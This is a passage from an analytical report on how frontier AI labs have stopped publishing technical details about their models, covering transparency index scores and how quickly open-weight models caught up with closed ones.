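Soon after the release, people accused Meta of training the models on test questions. A Meta executive replied on X that this was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Readers could not settle the matter from the documents because Meta had not listed the training data. In the Llama 3 paper, Meta had at least stated that it kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the final stage of training, where they would have had the most effect.

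Meta reorganised its AI work after Llama 4 disappointed. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Fortune. In July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because much more capable AI would bring new safety concerns.

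That autumn The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had added another review before its older research group, FAIR, could publish papers. FAIR had built the first LLaMA models. The report resembles those about DeepMind but is weaker evidence, because it relied on unnamed employees, whereas DeepMind confirmed that its policy had changed.

The new unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, and Meta kept the weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta did publish a Safety & Preparedness Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including helping with biological and chemical weapons. Its documents for Muse Spark therefore look much like those that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, which cover risks in far more detail than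 how the models were built.

Meta gave one technical figure for Muse Spark, and only as a comparison. VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* quotes the company's statement that its new methods reach the same capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute than Llama 4 Maverick". Readers can convert this into a number because Maverick's older model card was more open. By the usual formula, Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the new methods would need less than 2.2 × 10²³ to match it, which is below GPT-3's total. This estimate excludes the compute for the much larger model that Meta used to help train Maverick. It also can't be used to work out how much compute went into Muse Spark itself, which is more capable than Maverick.

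### The missing sources of training data

Like the other labs, DeepSeek and Meta are most secretive about their training data. In the V3 report, DeepSeek says it used more mathematics, code and languages than for V2, but it doesn't give each category's share of the data or name any sources. Meta gives shares by subject for Llama 3, but says only that the data came from "a variety of data sources" and that much of it came from the web. Neither paper has anything like the table of sources in the GPT-3 paper.

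Meta used to be more specific about its training data. Its paper on the first LLaMA models, published in February 2023, named every source and its share of the data. One source was Books3, a collection of pirated books. That July, several authors sued Meta for copyright infringement and cited the paper as evidence. The Llama 2 paper, published later that month, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. In 2025, after two years of litigation, a judge ruled in Meta's favour on the use of the books for training.

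Meta went on publishing the architecture, hyperparameters and hardware, which would help a competitor, but stopped naming its data sources, information that had helped the authors' lawyers. This is better evidence for the copyright motive than anything in OpenAI's record. But Meta had probably finished most of the Llama 2 paper before the authors sued, so the timing isn't proof. Meta may also have come to see its data as a commercial advantage. In the Llama 3 paper, it credits the improvement over earlier models mainly to better data and larger scale, and says the architecture changed little.

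### GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 compared

The table covers what the companies published themselves, in the main report unless it states otherwise.

| Item | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3, largest model (July 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Withheld | 405 billion, dense | 671 billion, 37 billion per token |
| Layers and width | Withheld | 126 layers, 16,384 wide | 61 layers, 7,168 wide |
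| Training tokens | Withheld | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Data mix | Withheld | Shares for four subject areas | More mathematics and code than V2, no shares |
| Data sources | "Public and licensed" only | Not named | Not named; web pages and e-books, according to the R1 paper |
| Compute | Withheld | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No total, but about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula |
| Chips | Withheld | Up to 16,000 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
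| Peak learning rate | Withheld | 0.00008 | 0.00022 |
| Problems in training | Test questions in the training data | 466 interruptions in 54 days | Unstable variant of 8-bit training |
| Weights | Withheld | Released | Released |
| Stated motive | Competition and safety, as reasons to withhold | To encourage innovation and a responsible path to AGI | To advance open models on the way to AGI |

DeepSeek says its ultimate goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It presents open models as its chosen route but doesn't explain why openness would get it there sooner. It also hopes that V3 will help outside developers improve at coding tasks. DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive. When it published the V3 report, it was much less well known than OpenAI or Google, so it had more to gain from attention and recruits.

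Meta was more explicit about its business reasons. When it released the largest Llama 3 model, Zuckerberg argued that giving the model away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed technology. Both arguments were about releasing weights, but the first also applies to publishing methods.

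The first argument has since weakened. Meta launched Muse Spark with an API preview for selected partners, and by July 2026 Zuckerberg was promoting version 1.1 for its low cost. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that he has promised new open-source models in the Muse family. Meta could keep that promise by releasing weights with a short model card, as it did for Llama 4, without publishing another paper like the one for Llama 3.

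## How large is the retreat when it is measured?

Comparing individual reports shows what a lab withheld about one model, but not how common withholding is. To measure that, researchers have scored companies on a disclosure checklist, counted papers at scientific conferences, and recorded which facts about well-known models are public. Most of the numbers have gone down, but several of the declines have explanations other than secrecy.

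### Three editions of a transparency index

The best-known checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that can be adapted to many uses. The researchers assess each company's leading model on 100 yes-or-no questions and give a point for each sufficient disclosure. About a third of the questions cover what goes into the model, such as data and compute, another third cover the model itself, and the rest cover how it is distributed and used. Two researchers score every answer separately, and companies can contest the results.

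The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method both times, so the rise and the sharp fall may partly reflect those changes.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the first edition's questions but asked companies to write reports answering them. For the first edition, the researchers had searched for public information themselves. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which explains much of the 21-point rise in the average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50 points with the same model as in the first edition. OpenAI, also assessed on the same model (GPT-4), gained one point.

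*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 55 new questions, 36 adapted from the old list and only nine left unchanged. Some are stricter than before. For example, a company could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote the reports for six companies that declined, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Those six averaged 25 points, against 54 for the companies that wrote their own. Part of the gap exists because outsiders can't find facts that a company has never published. But the companies that declined also seem less open in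 general. On six questions about things anyone can see, such as whether the weights are available, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others.

The average fell 17 points mostly because the list of companies changed. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell only six points on average, from about 55 to 49. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63, while the four that joined it (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image company Midjourney) averaged 21.5. Stricter questions probably account for some of the six-point drop.

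### Which companies fell

Differences between companies are more informative than the average, because every company faced the same new questions in 2025. IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer gained 16. The other seven that appear in both editions lost about 15 on average. Mistral, a French company, lost the most, dropping 37 points after it replaced a model with open weights by a closed one. Six companies have been in all three editions:

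| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |

Meta and OpenAI went from the top of this group to the bottom. Meta's score fell 29 points from 2024 to 2025, which is consistent with what it published. The 2024 score was for Llama 2, which had a detailed paper, and the 2025 score was for Llama 4, which had none. OpenAI's 14-point fall is more surprising because the report for GPT-4, the model behind its 2024 score, already left out technical details. Some of OpenAI's loss was in other areas, such as how it enforces its rules for users. It had described this in the GPT-4 system card but said much less about it for o3, the reasoning model behind its 2025 score.

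Wan and colleagues also looked for facts that a company disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025. These cases are cleaner evidence than the totals. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 and named none in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the amount of training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) for its older model, but neither for its newer one. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours. The researchers count this as a partial loss, although GPU-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating training compute.

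Few of the index's questions account for delay. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's authors, reports that Google was late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. A late report can still earn most of the points, even if it would have been more useful to a competitor months earlier.

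No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the project's website still presented the December 2025 results as the latest. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 organisations, but it examines how they document their models' effects after release, and that information would not help anyone build a model.

### Scores for data, compute and methods

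The 2025 index has separate scores for the subjects that matter most to a competitor. The table gives the percentage of points each company earned in four of them, and its total score out of 100.

| Company and model | How it obtained data | Size and content of data | Compute | Basic facts about the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 46 |
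| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 41 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 14 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% | 31 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% | 32 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% | 26 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% | 41 |

The averages make the frontier labs look more open than they are. IBM and Writer got full marks for disclosing compute, and without them the average would be 12% instead of 26%. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute were the most secretive about it.

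The compute score is a rough guide to what a rival can learn, because it includes disclosures about water use and carbon emissions, which are of little help to a competitor. IBM and Writer were the only companies to get a point for disclosing the compute used in the final training run. DeepSeek did not get that point for R1, although readers can calculate the training compute for its base model, V3.

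IBM also published a cost breakdown, which estimates that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost $10 million, of which the final run of the main training stage took only $2 million. Data processing took $4 million, the search for good hyperparameters $2 million, and later training and its experiments the other $2 million. If other developers spend in similar proportions, a published figure for the final run leaves out most of what a newcomer would have to pay for. But the company Writer gave a very different split, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development, so IBM's proportions may not apply elsewhere.

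The index has only three questions on training methods, and the researchers didn't publish a percentage for them. About half the companies described the stages of training and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released code that would let others train its model. None of the 100 questions is about hyperparameters such as the learning rate or batch size, so the index can't measure how far companies have stopped publishing them.

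Some companies told the researchers why they had left answers out. Google wrote that its compute and parameter figures "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" if it also described the architecture and training data. That concern is technically sound, since anyone who knows a model's active parameters and training compute can calculate the number of training tokens. On 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic said it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It evidently has a commercial reason as well as the one it gave in 2023, when it said it was secretive about capabilities research to avoid speeding up AI progress.

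### Low scores for companies with open weights

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (the Chinese company behind the Qwen models) average about 30 points, even though all three released their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also released theirs, average about 80. Companies that release weights therefore don't always answer the other questions.

The total scores are misleading about what a rival can learn. OpenAI scored three points more than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek published its model's design and a method for training it, while OpenAI published neither for o3. DeepSeek fell behind mostly on questions about what happens after release. It scored zero on disclosing who uses the model, how it monitors misuse and what protections it offers other developers, and OpenAI got full marks on the last of these.

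This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to inform customers, regulators and the public. For a company trying to build a competing model, the columns on compute and basic facts are more useful, and DeepSeek scores far higher in them than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Papers with authors from industry

Several groups have measured the retreat by counting papers, though a lab can publish hundreds of papers on other subjects while revealing nothing about its leading model. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used a language model to classify all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. It counted a paper as industry work if at least one author was affiliated with a company. Industry's share of papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen noticeably.

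Companies could have published more papers each year and still lost share to universities, because these conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. The count also gives a Google DeepMind paper the same weight as a paper with a single author from a small company.

The researchers also checked whether each paper documented seven things that help others repeat an experiment, including its code, data, hardware and settings. The share of experimental papers that documented at least five rose from 8% to 43% over the decade, and the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%. Academic papers were better documented than industry papers until 2017, but industry papers have been ahead since 2018. Over the whole period, the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

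Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish at conferences may be essentially academic research, with code and data that no longer give a competitive edge. This would fit Google's reported rules, which let researchers publish a finding once it has lost some of its commercial value. The study can't confirm the suggestion because its data don't include the papers that companies hold back.

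The second count is weaker evidence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten conferences and used their acknowledgements to identify who funded the work. The share with industry funding rose to 11% in 2020 and then fell to 9% in 2022, which the paper reports as a 14% relative decline. Company researchers may not thank their own employer for funding, so this method probably misses many papers written inside the labs. The count also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database didn't cover it.

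The data end before Google's reported rule of February 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4 report, so neither can have caused the fall. Gnewuch and Ruas mention other possible causes, such as cost-cutting and the growing habit of posting papers online without submitting them to a conference. Papers posted online are still public, so competitors lose nothing from that change. The timing suggests that companies were already moving away from conferences before frontier labs stopped describing their models.

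### AI companies without papers

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and colleagues posted a preprint about private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. According to 许, they identified all 317 such companies that had existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints in which a company researcher had a leading role. More than half of the companies had none. The rest had produced 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed. 许 defines a leading role as first or corresponding author, but a passage quoted on the blog Roughly Daily defines it as first or last author.

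The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

These figures don't show a retreat, because many of the companies may never have published research. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have little to write a paper about. The study also covers only private companies, which excludes Google and Meta, and it doesn't count the blog posts and technical reports where AI companies now describe most of their models. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and extend the work. By that standard, a system card that left out the architecture would be of little use to a rival, even if it appeared in a prestigious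 journal.

### What is known about notable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 had no public training code and four had fully open code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The models come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Its staff choose models for their performance, historical importance or number of citations. The numbers may change as Epoch adds models. The report's web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, already counts 59 American models for 2025, compared with 50 in the main report.

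This is a large change, but it doesn't show that individual companies became more secretive. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 models and universities alone made one, and the companies' share had grown steadily for a decade. Universities release code more often, as Besiroglu and colleagues found, so the share of models with open code would have fallen even if no company had changed its practices. The frontier labs also weren't fully open to begin with. OpenAI, for example, didn't release the training code for GPT-3 in 2020.

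Parameter counts are a clearer case, because labs used to publish them. Stanford HAI reports that the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are not public. The highest parameter counts in the database have stayed near one trillion for three years, which probably reflects which companies still publish the number more than the size of the largest models.

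Training compute still appears to rise smoothly in the same database because Epoch estimates it when a company doesn't report it. Its researchers use the hardware and training time if they know them, or the number of parameters and training tokens. When they have neither, they may compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This last method assumes the usual relationship between compute and performance, so it can't show whether a lab has learned to get better results from less compute, which is what a competitor would most like to know.

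### Which knowledge disappeared

The clearest loss is basic numbers about the strongest closed models. In 2022 anyone could look up the parameter count, training tokens and compute of Google's best model. By 2025 Google and OpenAI scored no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, and Anthropic scored one out of four. Companies that release weights still publish most of these facts, so rivals can learn how to build a strong model, but not how the leading closed models differ from it.

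Details of training data were already scarce before the retreat began. Companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions of the index, and even the GPT-3 paper was vague about the books GPT-3 was trained on. No broad measure covers hyperparameters, but the reports for individual models show that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have largely stopped publishing them for their leading models.

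Far more general machine learning research is published now than in 2020, and more of it comes with code. The main loss for outsiders is that they can no longer tell which of the published methods the leading closed models use.

Paper counts would also not capture the secrecy that slows rivals most. If Google held back one paper as important as Chinchilla each year and published everything else, the totals would hardly change.

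## Did rivals take longer to catch up after the details were withheld?

The available figures mostly suggest that rivals caught up faster after labs began withholding details. Developers of open-weight models took 23 months to match the capability of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in detail, and about 16 months to match that of GPT-4, whose details it withheld. But these two figures come from different tests, and estimates of the catch-up time for more recent models range from two to ten months, partly because analysts count different things.

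### Computing a lag

To compute a lag, an analyst chooses a test and a model that is catching up, then finds the first date on which a leading model scored at least as well:

lag = date the rival reached the score − date the leader first reached it

Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

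Even for this pair, the lag depends on which date is used. Moonshot had started selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and measured to that date the lag was only 52 days. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so anyone who wanted open weights had to accept the level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. That lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so an average over days will usually be longer than an average over releases.

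All these lags are for gaps that a rival has already closed. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with a score of 368, and nobody can calculate the open models' lag until one of them reaches that score.

### The baseline from GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, measures how quickly others caught up with GPT-3 after OpenAI published its paper in May 2020. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months later, in December 2020. Meta released OPT-175B, which Cottier considers about as good as GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

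Nobody outside DeepMind could have measured the seven-month gap at the time, because the lab did not publish Gopher until December 2021. From the public record, DeepMind appeared to take 18 months to catch up. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published Gopher about nine months earlier than it did, and that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months.

Cottier counted a model as a replication only if its developer used the same architecture as the original and trained it from scratch, and the model scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Besides Meta, the only group he knew of that had explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3 was the research collective EleutherAI, which hadn't succeeded.

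Researchers needed Meta's approval to download OPT-175B. In November 2022 Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and that anyone could download immediately. If catching up means releasing such a model, the lag was already more than 29 months. The lag for GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in detail, could therefore be 7, 18, 23 or more than 29 months, depending on which event counts as catching up. A comparison with GPT-4 has to use the same kind of event for both models.

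### When others matched GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from scores on many benchmarks, is the most useful scale for working out when other models matched GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

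| Model | Weights | Release | ECI | Time after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | Closed | 14 March 2023 | 126.0 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 March 2024 | 127.0 | 12 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Open | 7 May 2024 | 124.4 | 14 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 14 May 2024 | 127.3 | 14 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 23 July 2024 | 129.1 | 16 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 21 months |

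Rivals with closed models took about a year to catch up with GPT-4. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4, but the version in the table came out in May.

The date when an open-weight model first matched GPT-4 depends on how close the scores have to be. DeepSeek-V2 scored slightly below GPT-4, but GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 121.5 to 134.0, so the difference means little. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. If a model has to score higher than GPT-4, the first to catch up was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

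The catch-up time also depends on which version of GPT-4 the analyst picks. OpenAI's June 2023 version scores 121.8, over four points below the original. Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B passed that score in April 2024, 10 months after the June version came out.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found a slower catch-up using four other benchmarks from the period, which covered school mathematics, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. On their combined score, open models did not overtake even GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B. They drew level with GPT-4o, OpenAI's May 2024 successor to GPT-4, seven months after its release, when DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

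Set beside the GPT-3 figures, the ECI dates look like this:

| Event | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A closed rival produces a better model | 7 months (Gopher) | Not known |
| A closed rival publishes or releases a better model | 18 months (Gopher) | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) |
| A developer releases the weights of a comparable model | 23 months (OPT-175B) | 14 to 16 months (DeepSeek-V2, Llama 3.1 405B) |

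Gopher's 7 months and Claude 3 Opus's 12 don't show that catching up took longer once OpenAI stopped publishing details, because the 7 months end when DeepMind produced its model and the 12 end when Anthropic released its own. Anthropic must have finished training Claude 3 Opus some time before releasing it in March 2024, so the comparable figure for GPT-4 is shorter than 12 months by an unknown amount.

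The last row is the best of the three comparisons because both events are public. But Epoch AI's table has no ECI score for GPT-3, Gopher or OPT-175B, so the 23-month figure depends on Cottier's assessment that OPT-175B was about as good as GPT-3. The comparison is also only one case, from a time when few companies were trying to catch up.

### How far closed labs trail one another

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withhold their methods from one another, so the lags between them are a useful check on whether secrecy slows rivals. On the ECI, these lags have become much shorter since GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google passed it with Gemini 3 Pro 103 days later. OpenAI narrowly retook the lead with GPT-5.2 after another 23 days. Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 56 days after GPT-5.2's release.

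The leaders were still close together that autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, matching Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than two months old. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

These figures show how soon the fastest rival matched the leader, and a particular lab can take longer. Anthropic came within 0.11 points of GPT-5 when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but it didn't exceed GPT-5's score until Opus 4.6. The lag is 3.6 months if Opus 4.5 counts as a match and 6 months if it doesn't. The confidence interval for each model spans about ten points, so a difference of 0.11 is too small to show which was better.

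### Estimates for open-weight models since 2024

In late 2024 Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about a year, using individual benchmarks. Most later estimates are shorter:

| Published | Source | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
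| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Four benchmarks for AI agents | 4.8 to 6 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | 2 to 3 months for the best open model |

Epoch AI's two ECI estimates average the lag in different ways. For October 2025, it measured how long open models took to reach each score and averaged over the range of scores. For May 2026, it averaged over days, measuring how much earlier closed models had reached the level of the best open-weight model available on each day. Some of the increase from 3.5 to 4 months may come from this change in method. The 90% confidence interval for the earlier estimate, 1.1 to 5.3 months, also includes 4 months.

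The rule for deciding when a model has caught up has a larger effect. Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index for each one. It counted an open model as plausibly caught up with an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples. This rule is generous, because a model can meet it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI instead required a higher score on the index itself, the average lag rose from four months to six.

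The stricter figure also fits the gap in points better. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026. The best closed models rose from 130 points in June 2024 to 159 in April 2026, or about 1.3 points a month. At that rate, 8 points is about six months of progress.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a longer lag on longer tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the network result less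 weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. The furniture figure comes from a test of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA products, reported in *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's research.

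### How one model can have several lags

Estimates of how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed the best closed models depend heavily on the test. According to Epoch AI, it was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of July 2024, so there was practically no gap. Raschka puts the gap at 71 days. On the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues used, it was the first open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had replaced as its best model 16 months earlier.

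Kimi K3.1 Pro's catch-up time varies less between measures, but still by months. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, it matched Claude Fable 5.1. On the company's Intelligence Index, according to Willison, it scored 55, two points more than Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions. On cyberattacks, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with a model Anthropic released in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

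So the estimates in the table can't be treated as a single trend from a year down to three months. They use different rules, and they are also affected by saturated benchmarks, training aimed at public tests, unreleased models and the delay between training and release.

### Worn-out benchmarks

A benchmark stops separating models once the best ones answer nearly everything correctly. The leader's score can barely rise, so followers soon reach it and the lag seems to vanish, even if the leader is still improving at harder work. The gap reappears when testers introduce a harder benchmark. Lambert (2026) says in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the field changes what it tests about every 12 to 18 months.

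Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. They measure catch-up time from the first important closed model of an era to the first open model that matches it. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They conclude that the catch-up time roughly halves with each era.

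The result depends heavily on which closed model is used as the starting point. The current era is measured from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, because many experts consider it the first reliable agent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it five months later, in April 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. With only three eras and a choice of starting points, the halving of catch-up times describes the cases chosen but doesn't establish a general rule.

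### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which may raise its score more than its usefulness. If developers of open-weight models do this more than closed labs, public benchmarks make the lag look too short. Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private.

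In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag was the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since.

The private tests may exaggerate the lag, though. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty setup there can lower a model's score. Closed labs have also had some exposure to a few of these tests, which could have raised their models' scores.

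Lambert thinks leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American closed labs do, because they want people to see them as close behind. But he thinks it would be wrong to attribute their results to this, since the models are strong in practice. Closed models can also fall short of their benchmark scores. He says Google's Gemini 3 had incredible results but people hardly used it for agents.

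Similarly, SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the firm's own benchmarks. This is partly because Anthropic has built better tools around Fable 5.

### Unreleased models and training dates

A lab's best public model may not be its best model. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without help, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that Z.ai's open-weight model had similar abilities within five months. An analyst who counted only public models would leave out Mythos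 Preview, measure the lag from a later release and find a shorter one.

Even when a lab releases a model, it has the capability before the release date. OpenAI finished training 218 days before it released GPT-4, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so it had the model by August 2022. Llama 3.1 405B came out more than 23 months after that, compared with 16 months after GPT-4's release. Meta also spent some time preparing its model for release, so the lag between the two finished models was probably less than 23 months.

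A change in these waiting times can look like a change in how fast rivals learn. If a leader spends longer on safety tests while its rivals release models as soon as they finish them, the measured lag shrinks even though nobody is building models faster. Cloutier and colleagues doubted that longer waits explain the short lags of 2026. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable, roughly half as long as OpenAI waited with GPT-4.

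### The direction of the change

The fairest way to compare catch-up times is to use one index throughout and count a rival as caught up only when its score is higher. On the ECI, open-weight models took 16 months to pass GPT-4 and a little over 8 months to pass GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 did in April 2026. OpenAI had withheld the technical details of both GPT models.

The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is less certain because their lags were measured by different methods. Including the delays before release narrows the difference, with OpenAI's four-month delay bringing GPT-3's lag to 27 months, against more than 23 for GPT-4. GPT-4's lag is longer only if Llama 3.1 405B doesn't count as a match and DeepSeek-V3 is used instead, which gives more than 28 months. On most reasonable choices, then, the open-weight lag did not grow when OpenAI stopped publishing details, and it probably shrank.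 It has shrunk further since, and even the 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks is less than half of GPT-3's 23 months without the release delay.

It is much less clear whether the lag has grown or shrunk since early 2025. The comparison of 17 benchmarks shows it growing, and Epoch AI's average rose slightly. AISI found that the gap in cyberattack skills narrowed until July 2026 and then stayed about the same. These results could all be right, because they cover different skills.

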